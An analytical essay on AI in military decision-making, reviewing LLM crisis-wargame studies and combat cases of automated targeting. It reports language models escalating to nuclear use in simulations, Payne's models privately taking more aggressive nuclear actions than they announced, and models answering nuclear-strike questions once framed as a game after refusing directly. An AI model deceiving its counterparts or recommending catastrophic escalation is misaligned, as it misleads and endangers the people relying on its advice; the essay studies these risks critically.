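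When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But support for using either strike rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one, which looked moderate by comparison. If leaders react the same way, decision-support software that adds an extreme option to a list could make a slightly less extreme one easier to choose, even if every figure on the screen is correct.

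The experiment surveyed members of the public, not presidents, and did not include any AI. It supports the claim about human judgement much better than the claim that AI will make that judgement worse. For the second claim, Slovic and Lin rely on argument and a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving and a worried official suspects the worst. The American side's reaction to the DF-31s in the Pentagon simulation makes the official's mistake easy to believe.

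AI could also make nuclear warnings more reliable. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, mentions software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could look for sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Such software might have helped Petrov identify the false alarm. However, Agahi notes that deciding whether a launch is a real threat also requires political and military context that the software may lack. Engineers can't easily supply that context with training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime data and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use.

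Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House suggests extending this to all nuclear-armed states. That would rule out the most frightening arrangement, but a leader could still decide to launch because of a machine's mistaken warning or summary.

Some governments may also see an advantage in automation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is easier to believe if no leader can withdraw it at the last moment. But a leader who can't reconsider also loses the last chance to discover that the alarm was false.

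### Whether war still needs a political decision

Sceptics can point out that a gun can kill four soldiers, but governments decide whether to mobilise an army and keep fighting, and they have often declined to. In September 1983, two months before Able Archer, a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing everyone on board, and no war followed. Even the Gulf of Tonkin fits this view, because the United States was already deeply involved in Vietnam and the false report gave Johnson an opportunity to escalate more than a reason to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted researchers and officials from more realistic threats.

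Even if leaders still make the decisions, they may have less time and worse information. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race between the great powers to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They think miscalculation would be especially likely if leaders had to cope with huge streams of AI-generated data under that pressure. A state that feared a rival could destroy its missiles might be quick to fire, even if the fear was unjustified. They also doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge of launches. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and the idea might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. They grant that AI could make decisions more rational, but warn that it might overlook things people grasp intuitively.

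The sceptics are right that a war needs decisions by governments, but governments might decide badly for the reasons given in the reply. Those reasons matter most when a government could lose its weapons by waiting, as with the drone swarms. The patrol's government, by contrast, can close the road, demand the gun's records and take a week to decide, because four deaths at a checkpoint do not threaten its ability to respond later.

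The government may not be able to sign a ceasefire in two days. Ministers who opposed the deal can now cite four deaths, and the fighting could resume without either government deciding to start a new war.

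## What simulated crises with language models show

The ministers deciding how to respond to the checkpoint shooting might ask a language model to summarise the incident, predict the other government's next step or list their options. Researchers study what advice such a model tends to give by putting it in invented crises and telling it to act as a national leader.

In most of these games, a program sends the model a description of its country, its rival, the dispute and the available moves. The model returns a move, usually with its reasoning, and the program works out the result and prompts it for the next one. Militaries are trying similar set-ups. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about a NATO-Russia conflict in the Arctic, in which AI played Russia and had to produce a single national decision each turn.

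Advising a government is a very different task from choosing a drone's targets. The label that a drone's software gives an object is usually right or wrong, but a language model chooses between actions such as sanctions and an air strike, and experts may disagree about which is best. The model's choice is also only advice to a person, who makes the decision. These experiments are therefore evidence about how governments might come to choose war, but they provide very little evidence about whether two drone swarms would start shooting at each other.

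### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight countries through 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, it was the only model not trained further on human ratings of its answers.

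Max Lamparth, who also worked on that study, and other colleagues then compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The simulation in this second study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the study found that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that changing the scenario shifts the models' answers. The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old.

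### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

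On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, then predicted the rival's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement or action until the turn was over.

This separation let Payne measure bluffing. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. For minor moves, 84% of Claude's announcements matched its actions, but its nuclear-level actions were usually more aggressive than those it had announced. A rival that had learned to trust Claude early in a crisis would usually have underestimated its nuclear-level actions.

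The models chose from a "ladder" of 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical rank. Payne also included accidents, which gave a nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of becoming a move up to three steps higher. The other side could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

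### Threats and use

Nuclear threats and nuclear use are easy to confuse in Payne's results because the figure for both is 95%. In 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides used nuclear signalling, for example by announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons or by moving them closer to the front. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than cities, in 95% of games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeated the figure for use, so headlines citing it followed the university's own account.

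The table shows how many of each model's 14 games reached each level.

| Level reached by the model | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use are probably somewhat too high, because they count any move at that level or above. Two of the higher moves, a demand for surrender with major cities as the targets and a final warning, are only threats, so a model could jump straight to one of them without firing a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if three games were counted only because of those threats, at least 17 of the 21 games would still have involved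 actual use. Some of that use may have been accidental, since the program could turn a threat against enemy forces into a tactical strike.

Most nuclear moves in the games were signals or threats, not strikes. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves that the opponent had a turn to answer, which excludes any move that ended a game. Only 28 of these were at the level of tactical use or above. Nearly every crisis eventually reached that level, but only after many moves below it.

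The threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the nuclear-level moves. After moves at or above tactical use, they did so 14% or 18% of the time; the paper gives both figures. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter article for the university, gives the 25% figure for tactical use alone, which again blurs the distinction.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned each into an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

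### Games that reward escalation

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But this may simply have been good play under the game's rules. The side that chose the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession would usually have brought a player closer to defeat. Civilian deaths also did not count in deciding who won.

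Some scenarios pushed the players towards nuclear war quite directly. One included a warning that the enemy might launch within hours, that the side which struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Gemini launched a deliberate all-out attack on the fourth turn of this scenario, but the warning did not make escalation inevitable. Claude received the same warning in another game and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. In its reasoning, it wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, a doubt similar to Petrov's about his satellites, and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to prevent.

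Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In a contest for minerals that it was about to lose, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave it a strong reluctance to escalate, which enough pressure could overcome. This is hard to check from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the change.

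### The model, the scenario or the rules

Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could write any move they liked. They avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

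League and Dawson suggest that the goals of a game, rather than the character of the model, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot prove this. Their game also differed from Payne's, which gave the models both clear objectives and a fixed menu of moves. To separate the effects of these two features, they propose running a few hundred games with one unchanging model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the menu. If nuclear use appeared whenever Red had a set goal, with or without a menu, the goal would be the cause. If it appeared only with a menu, listing nuclear strikes among the options might be enough to encourage them.

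Others blame the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because models trained on much the same writing avoided war in League and Dawson's first two versions.

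The rules can't be the whole explanation either. In one of Payne's scenarios, allies were watching to see whether each leader would back down. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games, but the difference is large. In a much simpler elimination game for three AI agents, *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) changed only the rule for who suffers the consequences, and found that such rules, like the choice of model, affect how safely models play.

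If goals turned out to be the main cause, that would be only slightly reassuring, because governments have goals too. An official who asks for help with a border dispute will probably want to resolve it on the country's own terms, and Red had the same instruction in the game that went nuclear.

### Instructions that reduced escalation

If set-up can increase escalation, it should also be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter tested this by repeating part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. They chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be harder to restrain. A score measured how escalatory each country's actions were, with peace talks counting as −2 and nuclear escalation as 60.

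One change was to the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A low temperature makes the model stick to its most likely words. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

| Set-up | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
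| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to plan how to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about how to de-escalate reduced escalation much more than telling it what researchers know about escalation. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, but the original set-up had produced few of them, an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across all ten. If most of those came from one or two simulations, their absence from the ten run with the instruction could partly be luck.

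Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careless set-up can make a model look much worse than it needs to, and that the fix is easy. But the fix works only if every user remembers to apply it. Even with it, the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less than they did without it. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. A model can be too restrained. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline, partly because its rivals learned that it would not respond to their escalation. An adviser that always recommended restraint could encourage an aggressor in the same way.

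### A larger test of nuclear decisions

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used less realistic scenarios so that they could collect more answers. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the model had five choices. It could decide not to escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the country's survival. They gave every version to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were more recent than most in the earlier studies, though their makers have since released newer ones.

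The difference between nuclear threats and nuclear use was much clearer here. Depending on the model, 8–22% of answers to the escalation scenarios recommended a nuclear threat, but fewer than 2% recommended nuclear use. Claude never recommended use, while Gemini did so most often, at 1.9%. Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

These low rates can be consistent with nuclear use in almost all of Payne's games because each game contains many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. In the actual games, the models also react to each other's threats, which could easily push the figure higher. A rate that sounds low for one piece of advice may therefore be much too high for a long crisis in which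 leaders ask for advice repeatedly.

The answers were also unstable. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. That is a demanding test, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question would give the same answer all five times on only 44% of them. But on 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same question and get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and a lower setting might make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

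The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of these recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and did not significantly reduce it for any.

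The multiple-choice format left out much of what a government can do in a crisis, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally or sending a private message. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives they gave resembled one of the original options, often with conditions attached. But the best response to an ambiguous incident like the checkpoint shooting may be to wait and ask for the gun's records, and the test does not measure whether a model knows what to ask for.

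### Comparing models with people

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Payne's models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios", but Payne's games had no human players. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but that doesn't show how people would play Payne's game. People might also use nuclear weapons in a game they could win by moving up an escalation ladder. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison, and they recommend collecting some.

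*Human vs. Machine* included human experts as players, and Payne describes its models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. This is the best evidence that the difference comes from the models and not just from the games. But the study used older models in one crisis without nuclear options, so it doesn't show how much more likely a current model would be than a person to recommend a nuclear strike.

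The games also cannot show how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models produce data about models, while the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model can imitate the way people forget things, hold grudges and care about surviving. But data about models is what we need to learn how a model would advise a government. League and Dawson make a similar point, arguing that people and AI may make future decisions together.

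### What a wargame can rule out

A wargame can reveal a dangerous weakness in a model, but it can't prove that the model is safe. One game in which a model recommends a nuclear strike because of a deadline shows that this can happen, while many peaceful games show only that it did not happen in those crises, with those instructions. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have found it rather cautious and been shocked by the next eight games. The same limit applies to games with human players, such as RAND's.

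Playing more games of the same kind doesn't show whether a model is biased. League and Dawson compare it to weighing meat on a scale that a butcher is pressing down with a thumb. A hundred weighings will give a very precise but wrong answer. Finding a bias requires comparing the model with other models, other rules or human decisions.

A model may also behave differently because it is in a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answer when the question is a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins immediately. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

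Testers can look for such failures more deliberately by adding deadlines, false intelligence and a rival that keeps escalating, and by repeating the tests whenever a company updates its model. The results would help a government decide which models to reject, but they wouldn't show how a tired official would respond to a model's advice. To learn that, researchers would need to put experienced officials through the same crisis with and without the model and compare their decisions. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a step in that direction, an April 2025 game that paired six human players with AI agents. The game was meant to find new ways for intelligence officers to work with AI, and it did not measure whether the AI made anyone more likely to start a war.

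## The record of automated targeting in combat

Wargames can't show how often automated targeting goes wrong in a real war. There is some evidence from combat, but most of it concerns systems that advised people or fired under human supervision. To calculate an error rate from any of these cases, somebody has to count both the wrong decisions and the correct ones of the same kind, including those that nobody noticed.

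### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks many aircraft at once and displays what its sensors detect. Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire. Aegis did not choose the target, and the crew had to identify the aircraft's type because the system could not.

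The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate. The first mistake came shortly after take-off, when an operator sent a radio query to the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies with a code. The reply was in a military mode used by Iranian F-14 fighters, which the airliner was not transmitting. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airport, which the Iranian military shared, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The reply may therefore have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

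The second mistake concerned altitude. Rogers received correct readings until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

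Software that read the altitude directly would not have made the second mistake. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, doubted that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. It was flying towards a ship that was already fighting Iranian boats, it did not answer warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The chairman also argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept the earlier one, "unidentified assumed hostile". He had an interest in defending the crew, but this point is convincing. Under the earlier label, a lack of information counted against the airliner, and a machine that followed the same rule might well have fired too.

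We can't calculate an error rate from this case without knowing how many aircraft American ships in the Gulf had classified under similar pressure and left alone.

### Patriot, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's software itself made the wrong identification. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

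Patriots also fired at two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. One was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. According to the British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004), the Patriot unit mistook it for a radar-homing missile. The other was a US Navy jet returning to its aircraft carrier. A Patriot unit mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

People supervised the system, but the Board describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and says the operators had learned in training to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to check each target, but this war had few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves also worked very badly. Exercises had revealed this beforehand, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A British minister's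 report, also quoted by The Register, blamed a "system error" and described the American troops as inexperienced and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

Patriot's errors are easier to count than most because an air force knows how many aircraft it sent up and notices when one doesn't return. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. But the same two mistakes can produce a very different rate when divided by something other than the number of engagements.

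| What is counted | Mistakes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Flights by coalition aircraft | 2 | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible observations of a friendly aircraft by a Patriot unit | 2 | Millions | About 1 in a million, or less |

All three rates are correct, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise one error in a million for a weapon even though almost a fifth of its launches were wrong. A pilot would care most about the second rate, while a commander about to approve a launch needs the first. Those two rates differ because coalition flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and a similar imbalance caused the false flags in the town example.

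The Board recommended giving operators more control, although it admitted that it often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed. More control would have helped only if the operators had information the software lacked. But a Patriot unit could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters.

The loss of the Tornado may also have contributed to the incident described earlier, in which an American pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto the pilot's F-16. If so, it is a rare real-world example of one automated mistake making the next shot more likely.

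### Lavender and the 10% figure

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to choose people to attack. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously. They described a decision-support system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter for Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked about 37,000 people at one point. Officers approved the targets, but one said that this took about 20 seconds each, mostly to check that the target was a man.

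The 10% error figure comes from the same officers. They said that staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to the armed groups, and that the army then approved the program for wide use. The army has not published this check.

Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This disagreement may be partly about wording, since a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions. But the army's own records could probably show whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or an hour on a name.

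If the 10 percent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were not fighters. As with Patriot, the error rate is much lower when measured against a different total. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so the program would have wrongly flagged about one in 600 of the people who weren't fighters.

The true error rate may have been higher than 10%. The staff presumably checked the program's flags against other intelligence, and wherever both were wrong, the check would have counted the flag as correct. The officers also said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold, and a sample taken at a strict threshold doesn't show the error rate at a looser one.

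The 10% figure also does not measure the share of civilians among the dead, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a correctly identified fighter could kill the fighter's family. According to the officers, the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. People set that limit, so better software would not have changed it.

### Project Maven in Barisha

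Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, trained software to find people and vehicles in drone video. It later grew into a targeting system built by Palantir. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published an investigation of Maven's early use. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) begins with the October 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha.

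Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected this account and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

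If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a recognition test. The commander made the error by treating the people in the vehicle as a threat, but could not have made it without the detection. Better detection gives people more things to judge, and this commander had to judge one of them in the middle of a raid.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

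The investigation also compares civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, a date from Manson's book. Airwars gathers reports from local and American news, social media, military statements and other organisations, then assesses how credible each claim is. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's numbers, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

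| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

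Software that finds more targets could explain the larger number of strikes, but so could a change in the rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that the general in charge of US forces in Africa said the looser rules allowed faster attacks. It also quotes a man with experience of strikes in Afghanistan and Africa, who said the checks were weaker in Africa and there was "almost no quality control". The investigation itself mentions the new rules and adds that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes.

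The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this rise could be due to chance. If the true risk had not changed and the strikes were independent, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in four.

The investigation also can't separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because the US government keeps that information secret (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Suppose Maven helped with only a third of the later strikes and the others harmed civilians as often as before. Nearly one in three strikes that used Maven would then have to have harmed civilians to raise the overall share to one in five. A rate that high would be a serious finding, but nobody outside the government can check whether it occurred.

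The numbers don't show that Maven caused the deaths or that it protected civilians, and Shabibi is right to challenge advocates on the claim of protection. Palantir told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. Manson's book reports that Maven's first models detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10%. But Maven's developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so it may have done better there.

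It would be fairer to start in March 2017 and compare the nine months before Maven arrived with the nine months after, because the looser rules applied throughout. That comparison would include fewer strikes, though, so chance would affect the result even more.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died. UN and Iranian officials said more than 100 of them were under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

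This history suggests that planners used an old record in which the building was still part of the base. A Tomahawk attacks a target that people have given it, so the missile did not pick the school itself, and Minab is at most a case of decision support.

AI's role in the decision is much less certain. The US military used AI to help select thousands of targets in this war, as The Decoder reported, but that doesn't show that software selected this one. Establishing that AI caused the strike would require further evidence that software proposed the building or that the pace of AI-assisted planning left people no time to check it. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but a developer in Kyiv would not normally know how American planners chose a target. The target's file should show who or what first listed the building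 and when somebody last reviewed it.

A person with an old map could have made the same mistake. The wall had been visible in satellite images for about ten years, so software could also have prevented the mistake by comparing the record with recent images. One known mistake among thousands of targets gives only a minimum error rate, because other wrong strikes may have attracted less attention than one that killed so many children.

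### The test near Bakhmut

In the cases so far, people approved the attack or at least supervised it. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test without supervision. Two years earlier, ten small drones had flown to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", with no radio link and no video sent back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him: "everything it sees will be killed". People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

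If this is true, the drones were autonomous weapons by any of the usual definitions, because people decided only where and when to use them and the drones chose the targets.

Almost all the evidence for the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies the technology for them, and so benefits if people believe that they work. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reported it as a manufacturer's claim. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits AI from controlling the last stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The ban gives the government a reason to stay silent whether or not the test took place. Some later accounts present the claim as fact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), for example, writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*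 that the drones killed at least two combatants.

Even if every word of the account is accurate, it is not enough to calculate an error rate. Ten drones went out and people later found perhaps three targets, so several drones may have missed, crashed or attacked something else. Later flights could find bodies and a wrecked truck but could not show what each drone had detected before it attacked. If the rule was to attack everything in the area, the software could hardly have made a false positive by that rule, and the safety of civilians would have depended on the people who chose the area.

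The test was apparently run only once. One academic inferred from this that it had shown the military advantage of keeping people involved, but the legal ban could also explain why it wasn't repeated.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), operators are believed to have programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and choose its final target there, such as a propane tank.

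Ukrainian investigators found that the drone had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Inside such drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, according to The Insider, and denied selling it in Russia.

These findings are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't prove that it chose its own target, because a drone that follows stored pictures of the ground to a fixed point would also need a camera and a computer but no antenna. The evidence for target selection comes from the software. Ukrainian experts said the computer was not encrypted and its code showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

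Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times' reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not include that of the drone that killed the three people. The story predates the deaths, however. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reported on 1 July that an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer and called it a bad sign.

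If the experts read the code correctly, the drone was an autonomous weapon, though a much more limited one than a Harpy, which searches a wide area. A person had chosen the petrol station, and the drone only had to find a tank there. Meduza's headline calls it "fully autonomous", which is accurate in that it had no operator but may suggest that the drone picked the people it killed.

The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded close by. The immediate cause was therefore probably a navigation failure, which could also happen to a missile that can't recognise anything. People made the more important decision, which was to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. A drone that worked perfectly would have blown up a propane tank there and might have killed more people.

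Without a link to the drone, its operator had no chance to call off the attack. An operator with a live picture might have seen the building or the people and turned the drone away, though one who wanted to hit the petrol station might have carried on.

Nobody outside Russia knows how many such drones have flown. Ukraine says Russia has tested them in Zaporizhzhia since May and launched them in waves. Some failed to explode. No one can calculate an error rate from the three deaths without knowing the number of flights and the intended target of each.

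### How often people make the same mistakes

To judge these systems, we also need to know how often people make the same mistakes without them. CNA found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan, but this doesn't show what share of their decisions were mistaken. The figure would still be half if soldiers made ten times as many mistakes of every kind. Single incidents, such as the *Gettysburg* shooting down a Navy jet, don't establish an error rate either, just as the *Vincennes* incident doesn't.

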